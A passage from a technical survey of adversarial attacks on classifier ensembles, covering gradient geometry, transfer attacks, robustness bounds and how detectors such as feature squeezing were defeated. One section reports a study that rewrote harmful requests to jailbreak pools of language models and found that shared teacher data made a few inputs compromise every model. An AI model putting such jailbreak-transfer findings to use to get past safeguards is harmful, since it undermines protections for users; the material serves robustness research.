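| 95.7° | −0.1 | 10 |
| 96.4° | −1/9 | None exists |

A defender can succeed without exact cancellation if the required perturbation exceeds the attacker's budget, for example 10 against a budget of 5. But most of the increase in the required perturbation comes in the last few degrees before cancellation. If the cosine is positive, the required perturbation stays below 1/√c however many members the defender adds. At 60°, it is less than 1.42 even with a thousand members.

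Positive cosines are likely among accurate members. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested classifiers that separate handwritten threes from sevens by shifting each image along the difference between the average three and the average seven, a direction that does not depend on any model. An L2 shift of 4 cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a quadratic model's from 99.3% to 51%, and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network was still 76% accurate. The linear model's weight vector had a cosine of 0.55 with the direction between the averages, and linear models that were not aligned with this direction classified the digits poorly. If every linear member has a cosine of at least 0.55 with one shared direction, moving an input along it fools them all within about 1.8 times the distance needed to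 fool the hardest member alone.

The same paper constructs a case where members learn different features. The researchers changed two center pixels so that the product of their values was negative in every image of a 3 and positive in every image of a 7. The quadratic model relied on this clue, which a linear model can't use. Ordinary perturbations then fooled only the linear model, and flipping the sign of the product fooled only the quadratic one. To fool both, an attacker has to combine the two changes. A perturbation's failure to transfer from one member to another is therefore poor evidence that no single perturbation fools both.

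With this geometry, fooling a hundred orthogonal linear members takes a perturbation only ten times as large as fooling one. The exponential benefit that *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* derives from independent failures does not carry over to the size of the perturbation an attacker needs.

### The diversity condition

In *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, Adam and Speciel (2020) aimed to design ensembles whose members have no common adversarial direction. Their diversity condition requires that, for every unaltered image x, no perturbation v satisfies v·∇f(x) < 0 for all members f, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of a member's confidence in the true class. They assume that members are approximately linear, so that moving against the gradient lowers this confidence. The condition holds exactly when the convex hull of the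 members' gradients at each x contains the origin. Margins do not affect the condition, because dividing a gradient by its margin changes its length but not its direction.

To measure how far an ensemble is from meeting the condition, they defined the gradient diversity rating. It is the share of all possible directions that lower every member's confidence, averaged over test images. These directions form a cone:

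- For one member, the rating is 1/2.
- For two members whose gradients meet at an angle θ, it is (180° − θ)/360°, which gives 1/4 at 90° and 1/6 at 120°.
- For M independently trained members, whose gradients tend to be roughly orthogonal, it is about 1/2ᴹ.

A rating of zero meets the condition. For five or more members, the cone's size is hard to compute exactly, so Adam and Speciel suggest estimating it from random directions.

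An ensemble can have a low rating and still be fooled by a small perturbation. Ten orthogonal gradients give a rating of about 0.1%, which would hinder an attacker who guessed directions at random. But an attacker with white-box access can compute the direction, and by the hull formula needs only 3.16 times the perturbation that fools one member. The rating also leaves out how robust each member is. As Adam and Speciel point out, three copies of an adversarially trained model have a rating of 0.5 and may still resist attacks better than three ordinary models with a rating of 1/8. Even a useless ensemble, in which each member always returns a different fixed class, has a perfect rating of zero.

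Adam and Speciel tested the measure on ensembles of three networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They trained some of the ensembles with an extra term that spread the gradients apart. An attack counted as successful only if all three networks gave the same wrong label. They also divided this success rate by the product of the success rates against the individual networks, a ratio that would be about 1 if the networks failed independently.

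Both figures tended to be lower for ensembles with lower ratings, most clearly at small budgets. At large budgets, PGD often succeeded whether or not the training had spread the gradients. This fits the idea that fooling every member of a diverse ensemble takes a larger perturbation but is still possible. But the PGD results were noisy because they came from only 500 images.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, had already penalized high cosines between members' gradients during training. Adam and Speciel object that this does little for large ensembles, because even the most spread-out arrangement of many gradients is nearly orthogonal, much like the gradients of independently trained members. For ten members, that arrangement has an angle of 96.4° between each pair. This is only 6.4° past orthogonal, but common perturbations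 disappear at exactly that angle in the linear approximation, so small differences in angle can still matter a great deal if training can achieve them.

### Counting adversarial directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how much choice an attacker has by counting orthogonal perturbations that each fool a model. They call the space spanned by these perturbations the adversarial subspace, and the count its dimension. The size of the smallest common perturbation doesn't indicate how much choice the attacker has.

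For a linear member at distance r from an error, and an L2 budget ε in an input space of N dimensions, their lemma gives the largest possible count:

k = min(⌊(ε/r)²⌋, N)

To fool a member, a perturbation of length ε must extend at least r, the distance to an error, along that member's gradient. This is at least a fraction r/ε of the perturbation's length. The squares of these fractions can't add up to more than 1 across orthogonal perturbations, so at most (ε/r)² orthogonal perturbations can fool the member. If ε is five times r, the limit is 25.

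The hull formula extends this to several linear members. Let R be the length of the smallest perturbation that fools them all. Every common perturbation must extend at least R in the direction of p*, so the limit becomes ⌊(ε/R)²⌋. The attacker can reach this limit if the input has enough dimensions that affect no member's output. Against ten orthogonal members at equal distances, the attacker therefore has one tenth as many directions as against a single member.

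On real networks, the researchers computed the perturbations from the gradient at the original image and then tested them. With an L2 budget of 5 on MNIST, an average of 44.28 orthogonal perturbations per image fooled a fully connected network, and 24.87 of them also fooled a second, deeper network. For the most vulnerable images, over 200 fooled the first network. Random perturbations from the spanned space fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Two convolutional networks shared fewer perturbations. On average, 15.18 fooled the first, and only 2.24 of those also fooled the second. Random perturbations from that space still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

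### D4: members that use different frequencies

*Towards Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2022) describes an ensemble whose members have exactly orthogonal gradients. The system, first called D3 and later D4, detects AI-generated images, mainly of faces. It uses the discrete cosine transform to split an image into wave patterns of different frequencies and gives each member its own set, so a change confined to one member's frequencies doesn't affect the others.

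Splitting the frequencies among members works for deepfakes because image generators leave traces across the whole spectrum. A classifier that used only about 3% of the frequencies still detected fakes almost perfectly. Splitting the frequencies reduced detection performance by less than 1%, compared with 8% for splitting the pixels. The designers ranked frequencies by how much they mattered under attack and assigned them to members in turn, so that no member would be easy to attack.

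Their theory covers majority voting and at-least-one voting, a veto rule under which the system labels an image as fake if any member does. For at-least-one voting with an L2 budget, their lemma gives the number of shared orthogonal directions as

k = min(N, ⌊ε² · Σⱼ ‖gⱼ‖₂² / (Σⱼ γⱼ)²⌋)

where gⱼ is the gradient of member j's loss and γⱼ is the rise in loss that makes it err. If n members are nearly identical in these respects, the count is 1/n of that for a single member. For majority voting, the same expression applies to whichever ⌈n/2⌉ members the attacker targets. Five such members leave one fifth as many directions under at-least-one voting, and one third as many under majority voting.

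The proof adds the members' conditions together, so in general it gives only an upper bound on the number of shared directions. Suppose two members have orthogonal gradients of length 1 and need loss increases of 1 and 3. With a perturbation budget of 3, the formula gives one shared direction, but fooling both members requires a perturbation of length √10, or about 3.16.

A second lemma, for L∞ budgets, reduces the number of directions by a factor of n². Its proof assumes that the members' gradients are nonzero on separate coordinates, but even under that assumption the result fails in simple cases. Suppose each of two members has a gradient of 1 on its own four coordinates and 0 elsewhere, and each needs a loss increase of 4 to be fooled. Raising all eight coordinates by 1 fools both, but the lemma gives zero directions for a budget of 1.

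In this design, each member responds only to its own frequencies, so an attacker can in principle find the smallest perturbation that fools each one and add these perturbations together. If their L2 lengths are r₁, …, rₙ, the smallest perturbation that fools every member has length √(r₁² + … + rₙ²), ignoring the limits on valid pixel values. This formula also holds for deep networks with any amount of curvature. Splitting the frequencies therefore increases the size of the required perturbation by a predictable amount, but it can't prevent a common perturbation if each member has a weakness of its own.

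Hooda and colleagues tested D4 on faces generated by StyleGAN, using small convolutional networks trained adversarially with ten-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, D4 kept 100% accuracy, while competing ensemble defenses fell below 20%. With 1,000 attack steps and an L∞ budget of 8/255, D4 fell to 61% and the others to 0%. The standard attack had left D4 above 99.5% at 32/255. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 32/255, so D4's true robustness at the larger budget can't be above about 61%, and the standard attack must have missed many adversarial examples.

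Another version of the paper includes Norm-PGD, an attack better suited to ensembles. In that version, the system averages its members' probabilities. Ordinary PGD follows the gradient of the combined loss, while Norm-PGD first rescales each member's gradient to the same length so that one member can't dominate. The table gives accuracy after 500 steps at an L∞ budget of only 1/255.

| Number of members | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Norm-PGD |
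|---|---|---|
| 1, using all frequencies | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 51.9% | 23.4% |
| 4 | 87.9% | 26.5% |
| 8 | 55.3% | 1.2% |

Two or four members still did better than one, but eight gave almost no protection. Far weaker attacks had made the eight-member ensemble look very robust. With 100 steps and a budget eight times as large, its accuracy was 100% under PGD and 60% under Norm-PGD. Even the figures for two and four members are upper bounds.

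The approach also depends on the redundancy of deepfake traces. Members need more of the image to recognize an object than to detect a deepfake, and on CIFAR-10 the four-member version's accuracy was 59.8% at a perturbation size of 1/255, 1.2% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255.

### Where the linear picture fails

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* lists local linearity and the high dimension of the input space as two common explanations for adversarial examples.

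That 2023 paper notes that the two explanations can both be true. Small tests on MNIST support the linear explanation. When Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues added a second-order term, which captures curvature, to their approximation of a network's loss, the direction of the best perturbation barely changed. The best perturbation orthogonal to the gradient did not fool the network. In another test, they searched only the region around each image in which the network is exactly linear, and still found an adversarial example for 93% of images.

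Farther from the image, the linear approximation can make a shared error seem easier or harder to reach than it is. Once a perturbation makes a linear member err, going farther in the same direction never corrects the error, but a deep network may become correct again. If one member errs only between distances 1 and 2 along a line from the image and another errs only between 3 and 4, no point on that line fools both, even if their gradients at the image are perfectly aligned. Curved decision boundaries can also put a shared error region closer to the image than the approximation predicts.

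D4 provides an example of the second kind. Hooda and colleagues used gradients at the original image to construct orthogonal perturbations at a budget of 12/255. On average, 5 of these perturbations fooled a single classifier that used the full spectrum, compared with 2 for an ensemble of two members, 0.5 for four and 0.006 for eight. Norm-PGD, which recomputes the gradient after every step, fooled the same kind of ensemble on 98.8% of images with one twelfth of the budget, so the low average for eight members does not show that almost no adversarial examples exist.

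Proving that no common adversarial example exists requires a bound on the members' outputs over every allowed perturbation, which gradients at a single point can't provide. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, computed such bounds for MNIST networks, each trained to resist particular changes, such as those that start from an even digit. They bounded the average of the members' outputs. This also covers a unanimity rule, because if every member scores the same wrong class above the true one, so does the average. The method certified 72.7% of test images for a single network trained to resist all changes, 78.1% for an ensemble of two and 85.6% for an ensemble of ten. For the other 14.4%, a common adversarial example may or may not exist, because the bounds are too loose to certify some safe images.

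## How much must the attacker know about the members?

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker has every member's weights. A real attacker may have the weights of only some members, or only a few similar models. The attack must then transfer to members that were not used to build it.

Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, study a defense in which several models do the same job and each copy of the product contains one of them, chosen at random. They distinguish three attackers. A static attacker has one model and doesn't know that others exist. A skilled attacker also has one model, but knows about the others and uses attacks that tend to transfer between models. An oracle attacker has several models, for example by buying several copies, and attacks them jointly.

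### Knowing all the members but one

Abdelnabi and Fritz trained their models to be "adversarially disjoint", meaning an attack on one should rarely work on another. During training, they shifted each image along one model's loss gradient and penalized any resulting rise in another model's loss. Four networks of the same architecture, trained this way on CIFAR-10, averaged 94% accuracy on unaltered images.

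The simulated oracle attacker averaged the logits of the models it had and ran 20 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The altered images were then tested on each of the four models separately.

| Models used to build the attack | Accuracy of model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 95.1% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 0% | 92.2% | 88.8% |
| 3 | 88.8% | 94.7% | 0% | 92.5% |
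| 4 | 95.1% | 95.4% | 94.1% | 0% |
| 1, 2 | 0% | 0% | 95.9% | 90.8% |
| 1, 3 | 0% | 96.2% | 0% | 94.3% |
| 1, 4 | 0% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 0% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96.9% |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0% | 98.4% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The attack made any model it used almost useless, but any model left out kept an accuracy of at least 88.8%. Access to three of the four models gave the attacker no advantage against the fourth.

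How much the missing model matters depends on the combining rule. If the four models formed a single system that required unanimity, the fourth would block nearly every attack built on the other three. Under majority voting, three models are enough if they all choose the same wrong label. If the system picks a model at random, an attack on three of them works about three times in four.

A defender would have to keep the fourth model secret, but Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it. Replacing a model is difficult here. When Abdelnabi and Fritz added a fifth model without retraining the first four, accuracy under transferred attacks was 88.7%, compared with 95.1% when they trained all five together. Attackers can also collect models by buying copies. If each copy is equally likely to contain any of n models, an attacker needs an average of n(1 +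 1/2 + … + 1/n) purchases to get them all, which is about 8 for four models and 22 for eight.

Some of the accuracies in the table are higher than the models' 94% accuracy on unaltered images. This may be because the attack uses the true label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation carries information about that label. Training exposed each model to perturbations of this kind, and the models may have learned to use that information. Other kinds of attack transferred better. In the four-model set, high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples reduced the accuracy of the models left out to 84.3%, and the related elastic-net attack reduced it to 78.4%.

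### Having only substitutes

An attacker who has no access to the members can build the attack on substitutes, which are other models trained for the same task. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred such attacks and tested them under uniform conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-style images and an L∞ budget of 16/255. The substitute was usually ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The table shows the share of images that each target misclassified. ViT and Swin are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

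| Attack | VGG-16 (convolutional) | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps, one substitute | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| The same with momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| With momentum, four convolutional substitutes | Used as a substitute | 32.2% | 65.3% | 43.4% |
| OPS, one substitute | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |

Plain gradient steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but transferred poorly to other networks, because the perturbations fit ResNet-50 too closely. The more successful methods prevent this by carrying momentum from step to step, averaging gradients over transformed copies of the image, or looking for regions where the loss stays high across neighboring points. OPS, the strongest attack in the comparison, applies image transformations and random perturbations during the search.

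These success rates also imply that at least 75% of the images fooled all eight undefended networks. OPS failed on 0.2% of images against ResNet-50 itself and on between 1.2% and 9.4% against each of the other seven. The eight failure rates add up to 24.8%, so at most that share of the images could have failed against one or more networks. An attacker with only one of these networks could therefore make all eight fail on most images, although they might not all give the same wrong label.

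Success rates for targeted attacks are therefore more relevant to a unanimity rule, and they are lower. The L2T attack, which searches for the best combination of image transformations, made Swin output the attacker's chosen label on 84.3% of images, ViT on 41.5%, and the adversarially trained model on only 0.2%. OPS succeeded on 45.2% of images against the adversarially trained model but only 13.0% against ViT.

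The table's figures for the adversarially trained model count every wrong answer, including errors the model would have made without an attack. Even very weak attacks score about 40%, probably mostly because of these ordinary errors.

Wang, Ge and colleagues also found that several newer attacks transferred less well than an older one, VMI-FGSM, and they blame unfair comparisons in the original papers. A recently published transfer attack may therefore be a weak test of a defense.

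### Why attacks transfer

Models trained on similar data for the same task learn similar decision boundaries, particularly if they are accurate. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) cites this as the reason attacks transfer more between more accurate models. An ensemble designer who wants accurate members therefore must accept some shared weakness.

Different networks also rely on some of the same features. According to Wang, Ge and colleagues, the networks' intermediate layers have more in common than their final outputs, and targeted attacks that alter intermediate features tend to transfer better than those that alter the output scores. Attacks also transfer better between similar architectures. In the table, the attack with momentum transferred from one convolutional network to another four times as often as to ViT.

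Under a linear approximation, a small step along one member's gradient doesn't change the loss of another member whose gradient is orthogonal to it. Abdelnabi and Fritz tested whether training models to have different gradients was enough to stop transfer. When they trained three models with a penalty only on the cosine between gradients, transferred PGD examples reduced accuracy to 21%. With only a penalty on transferred loss, accuracy was 85.9%, and with both penalties it was 96.2%. They attribute the cosine penalty's failure to curvature, since a model's loss can rise along directions other than its gradient.

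Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, worked out how much curvature matters. Their upper bound concerns a targeted attack on two models, F and G, with an L2 budget ε. The probability that both models classify the original input correctly and then both give the target label is at most

(ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB · (1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²)

as long as the denominator is positive. The terms are:

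- ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on unaltered inputs.
- ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model gives the target label on any unaltered input. It is high if both models confidently reject that label.
- B is the greatest length of either model's loss gradient.
- S_max is the highest cosine between the two models' loss gradients at any input and for any label.
- β measures curvature. The gradients at two points a distance d apart differ by at most βd, so a small β means a smooth model, and a linear loss has a β of zero.

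The bound follows in three steps:

1. No perturbation can line up with two gradients that point in different directions. For at least one model, the loss on the true label can therefore rise by at most εB · √((1 + S_max)/2), plus βε²/2 for curvature.
2. That model's loss on the target label can fall by at most εB + βε²/2.
3. The attack succeeds on that model only if the target label ends up with a loss no higher than the true label's. The true label's loss must then have been at least as large as the denominator before the attack. A model with a low average loss rarely starts that high, and Markov's inequality turns this into the ratio.

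This argument applies to every perturbation within the budget, however the attacker found it, so the bound also holds for an attacker who has both models.

To see why both conditions are necessary, suppose the average losses add up to 0.1, ℓ_min is 5, B is 5 and ε is 0.5.

| Curvature β | Gradients aligned (S_max = 1) | Gradients orthogonal (S_max = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bound | At most 14% |
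| 1 | No bound | At most 21% |
| 2 | No bound | At most 43% |
| 3 | No bound | No bound |

Orthogonal gradients give no guarantee once β reaches 3. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two jagged decision boundaries that run very close together but cross at right angles almost everywhere. The gradients are orthogonal, but a perturbation that crosses one boundary usually crosses the other.

They also proved a lower bound on the same probability, for an attack that succeeds against F with probability at least 1 − α:

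(1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)] / (c_G + ε) − [ε(1 − α) / (c_G + ε)] · √(2 − 2S_min)

Here η_F and η_G are the models' error rates on unaltered inputs, and S_min is the lowest cosine between their gradients. Both c_F and c_G are based on a ratio. Its numerator is the difference between the lowest loss for any label after the attack and the target label's loss before it, and its denominator is the length of the gradient for the target label. c_F is the largest value of this ratio over all inputs with βε²/2 added to the numerator, and c_G is the smallest with βε²/2 subtracted. If the gradients are always aligned, the square root is zero and the bound is at its highest. Greater curvature raises c_F and lowers c_G, which weakens the bound.

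This lower bound shows which properties encourage transfer, but it is a poor estimate of how much transfer occurs. Every successful attack transfers between two identical models, yet their bound is zero or less whenever c_G + ε is positive, because c_F is a maximum and c_G is a minimum of nearly the same quantity. The upper bound is more useful to a defender. It depends on dissimilar gradients and smoothness, and Yang and colleagues based a training method on these two properties.

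### Smoother members fail together more often

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Lowering L makes a single model more robust, because a small perturbation can then change its output only slightly. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks and lowered L by limiting how much each layer could stretch its input. As they tightened the limit, each network became more robust, but attacks transferred between the networks more often.

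They motivate this with a short inequality. If both models' losses are L-Lipschitz, then on examples built against F, the models' average losses differ by at most

2Lε + (the difference between their average losses on unaltered inputs)

An attack can change each model's loss by at most Lε, so a smaller L limits how far apart the attack can push the two losses. The evidence that a smaller L increases transfer comes from the experiments. The bound alone doesn't prove it, because two models can also have similar losses when both resist the attack.

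The finding can be consistent with the upper bound in *TRS*, even though B in that bound is also a Lipschitz constant of the loss and a smaller B reduces the chance that both models fail. The two papers measure transfer differently. *TRS* uses the probability that an attack fools both models, while Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measure how many of the attacks that fool the first model also fool the second. Suppose an attack fools the first model on 90% of images and 40% of those attacks transfer, so that both models fail on 36%. If smoothing reduces the first figure to 50% and raises the second to 60%, both models fail on only 30%, so the pair is safer even though the transfer rate has risen.

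Smoothing does reduce the benefit of adding members. The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks built on independently trained substitutes.

| Training | One member | Three members | Nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Smoothed | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| LOTOS | Not reported | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Smoothing one network raised its robust accuracy by about ten percentage points, while adding eight more smoothed networks raised it by only 1.3 points. LOTOS also smooths the networks, but it finds the input direction that each layer amplifies most and penalizes the matching layer in every other network for responding strongly to it, so that corresponding layers respond to different directions. With this penalty, going from three members to nine added 12.9 points.

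The networks trained with LOTOS were individually less robust than the smoothed ones, so the improvement came from reduced transfer. The attacks on whole ensembles used only substitute networks, so these tests don't show how LOTOS would fare against an attacker who has all nine networks.

### One input for all members, or several

If different organizations use the models separately, the attacker no longer needs one input that fools them all and can send each organization a different one. The relevant question is then how many inputs it takes to compromise every model. In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a measure of this, called Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR). For a pool of M models and a required share 1 − δ,

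SAR = (1/M) · (the smallest number of allowed inputs that together compromise at least (1 − δ)M models)

All the inputs must be altered versions of the same original. A model counts as compromised if at least one of the inputs makes it fail. If no set of inputs compromises enough models, SAR is defined as 1.

Suppose a pool has four models and δ is zero, so the attacker must compromise all of them. SAR is 1/4 if one input is enough and 1/2 if it takes two. In the second case, a unanimity rule would stop the attacker because no single input fools all four models. But if the models worked separately, an attacker who could send two inputs would compromise the whole pool.

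Low transfer rates don't guarantee a high SAR. Attacks on one of the disjoint models rarely transferred to the others, but the joint attack fooled all four with a single input on at least 99.7% of images. For those images, SAR is 1/4, its lowest possible value.

Finding the exact value is NP-hard, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy estimate:

1. Search for one input that compromises as many of the remaining models as possible.
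2. Count that input and remove the models it compromises. If it compromises none, attack one model by itself, and set that model aside if this fails too.
3. Repeat until the inputs have compromised the required share or no models remain.

Let k* be the minimum number of inputs needed to compromise τ models. If every search finds an input that compromises at least a fraction a of the models that the best possible input would, the estimate of k* lies between k* and (1 + ln τ / a) · k*. For eight models and a perfect search (a = 1), the upper limit is about three times k*. Nobody knows a in practice, and no efficient search can guarantee a positive value in general unless P equals NP. A low estimate therefore proves that the models share weaknesses, but a high estimate may only be the result of a poor attack.

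The researchers tested the measure on three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers. In the least diverse pool, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The middle pool also varied the training procedure and data, and the most diverse pool varied the architecture as well. At an L∞ budget of 0.05, SAR was substantially higher for the most diverse pool, and remained higher at larger budgets. But this pool consisted mostly of convolutional networks, while the others contained only simpler ones, so some of the difference may come from members that were harder to fool individually. The joint attack may also have missed some shared weaknesses, because it maximized the members' average cross-entropy, which can focus the attack on members it has already fooled.

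A second experiment used the same diverse models but gave them a common teacher. A ResNet-18 network labeled 240,000 images of handwritten digits, and the 20 models trained further on those labels, a process called distillation. The number of inputs needed to compromise 85% of the pool dropped substantially, while the success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed. Varied architectures did not keep the models' weaknesses separate once they had learned from the same teacher.

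For language models, the researchers altered harmful requests and counted a model as compromised if a classifier judged its response harmful. One pool had six models, five from the Qwen family, and the other had eight from five developers. Both pools were fine-tuned on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, and then on text from Claude Opus. The table shows the average number of inputs per request.

| Pool | To compromise every model | To compromise half |
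|---|---|---|
| Six models, original | 3.26 | 1.22 |
| After DeepSeek-R1 text | 3.07 | 1.21 |
| After Claude Opus text as well | 1.73 | 1.01 |
| Eight models, original | 5.41 | 2.04 |
| After DeepSeek-R1 text | 4.07 | 1.49 |
| After Claude Opus text as well | 3.82 | 1.40 |

The DeepSeek-R1 text had the larger effect on the eight-model pool, and the Claude text on the six-model pool. In a separate pool of ten small models, fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1 text reduced SAR at 85% coverage by 15.0%, while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%.

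These results support the idea that a common teacher concentrates weaknesses, but they don't rule out other causes. Fine-tuning may also have made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Models that once resisted every attack add to the count, so the averages can fall when those models become easier to break, even if they share no new weakness. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the Claude text came from Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and about whether the main test used 25 requests or 100.

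## Did detectors that cross-check one another hold up?

In 2017, Warren He, James Wei, Xinyun Chen, Nicholas Carlini and Dawn Song tested whether combining weak defenses produces a strong one. They attacked three ensembles, and all three failed. Two of them, feature squeezing and a group of specialist classifiers, had components meant to cover each other's weaknesses. The third combined three detectors that separate research teams had designed.

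He et al. drew 100 random test images from each dataset, dropped any that the classifier misclassified, and adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to each defense. They set no limit on the size of the perturbation. Without a limit, an attacker can turn any image into a picture of something else, so a high success rate means little without the average L2 distortion.

| Defense | Dataset | No defense | Strongest component | Whole defense |
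|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | Not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors with a veto | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | Not reported | 0.18 |

The attacks on feature squeezing and the specialists succeeded on every image. With about 100 images, the attacks' true failure rate is unlikely to be above roughly 3%. The results don't show how the defenses would do on larger images, and two of the three defenses were tested on only one dataset.

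### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing compares a network's answers on an image, a copy with fewer colors and a smoothed copy. According to He and colleagues, an early version correctly sorted 99.74% of a test set in which half the images were altered. A follow-up note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), reports detection accuracy of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. The full paper, *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), covers eleven attacks, all of them static. The detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and it wrongly rejected between 4% and 8% of unaltered images.

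Warren He and colleagues first attacked the components separately. They attacked color reduction by running the attack on the network without rounding and checking after each step whether the rounded image also fooled it. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the smallest successful change. Rounding MNIST images to pure black and white nearly tripled the distortion needed to fool the network, from 1.38 to 3.86. The distortion was 1.69 with four gray levels and about the same as with no defense with eight or more. Smoothing gave almost no protection. The distortion was 1.29 with a 3×3 filter and only 0.612 with a 5×5 filter, perhaps because heavy blurring removes details that the classifier needs.

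Fooling the whole detector on MNIST took 23% more distortion than fooling color reduction alone. The detector flags an image when the largest gap between its three probability lists exceeds a threshold. For the altered MNIST images, that gap averaged 0.209, well below the threshold of 0.3076. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 0.168 for altered images and 0.225 for unaltered ones, so by the detector's own measure the altered images would have been less suspicious than the originals.

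On CIFAR-10, beating the whole defense oddly took less distortion than beating color reduction alone. An adversarial image that passes the full check gets similar answers on all three copies, so it nearly always fools the network on the rounded copy too. The attack on color reduction alone must therefore have missed smaller perturbations. The combined attack also used the gradient from the smoothed copy, which may have steered it toward changes that survive rounding. All the distortions in the table are upper bounds, since a better attack might need less.

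He and colleagues' description of the MNIST distortion as "still very small" is debatable. A typical MNIST digit has an L2 length of about 9.4, so a distortion of 4.76 is about half the length of the digit itself, as much as turning 23 black pixels fully white. The CIFAR-10 result is more damaging to the defense, because its distortion of 0.601 is only slightly above the usual budget of 0.5.

Xu and colleagues reran the attack on their own MNIST network. The network's outputs on clean images barely changed after squeezing, so they could lower the threshold to 0.0029. At that threshold, the untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images. Targeted attacks succeeded on 44% when the target was the next class in order and on 24% when it was the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The attack took about 20 seconds per image, 60 times as long as the original Carlini-Wagner attack.

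They also objected that the attack could change any pixel by any amount, and many of its images looked obviously suspicious. When they limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the untargeted attack succeeded on 1% of images and the targeted ones on none. These figures come from clipping the output of an attack designed to minimize L2 distortion, so an attack designed for the limit might do better. There is still good reason to expect a low success rate on MNIST, because rounding to black and white uses a cutoff of 0.5, and a change of 0.3 can't flip a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8. Most MNIST pixels start in those ranges, so the rounded copy given to the network still shows almost the original digit. Color photographs have many intermediate values, so rounding doesn't protect them in the same way.

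Even static attacks can get past the detector if they make larger changes. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, raised the strength settings of standard attacks and bypassed the detector on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 with "minimal visual distortion". Xu and colleagues had already seen signs of this weakness on CIFAR-10, where their detector caught only 21% of successful examples from the fast gradient sign method and 55% from its iterated version. They suspected that these attacks escaped because their changes were too large for the squeezing to remove.

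Xu and colleagues proposed randomness as a countermeasure. Drawing the black-and-white cutoff at random around 0.5 reduced the three attack success rates from 68%, 44% and 24% to 17%, 16% and 8%. An attacker who prepared for cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised the rates to 47%, 35% and 29%, the last of which is higher than the 24% without randomness. This attack required larger changes to the inputs.

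### The ensemble of specialists

In *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, Abbasi and Gagné (2017) observed that attacks on a given class usually cause it to be mistaken for only a few others. For each class, they listed the classes that accounted for at least 80% of these errors, then trained one specialist network on the listed classes and another on the rest. With ten classes, this gives 20 specialists, and a generalist trained on every class brings the total to 21. Each class belongs to one of the two groups in every pair, so ten specialists and the generalist can recognize it.

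If all eleven choose the same class, the system averages their probabilities. Otherwise it averages the outputs of all 21 networks, which He and colleagues describe as a majority vote. It can then reject any answer with confidence below 0.5.

This threshold makes the rule equivalent to unanimity. Suppose one of the eleven networks that cover a class gives a different class the highest probability. It then gives the original class at most 0.5, the other ten give it at most 1 each, and the ten networks that don't cover the class give it 0. The average is at most 10.5/21, or 0.5. In *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020) prove a slightly looser limit of 0.5 + 1/(2M), which is 0.52 for 21 members.

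In Abbasi and Gagné's original tests, the ensemble's confidence fell below 0.5 on most of the adversarial examples it misclassified, but it also fell on some unaltered CIFAR-10 images. They had built the adversarial examples against a separate network, so the tests measured whether the examples transferred to the ensemble and did not include a direct attack on it.

He et al. chose a random wrong class for each MNIST image and attacked only the eleven networks that could output that class. All eleven gave the target label every time. The researchers did not test CIFAR-10 because the networks' low accuracy there gave the system low confidence even on unaltered images.

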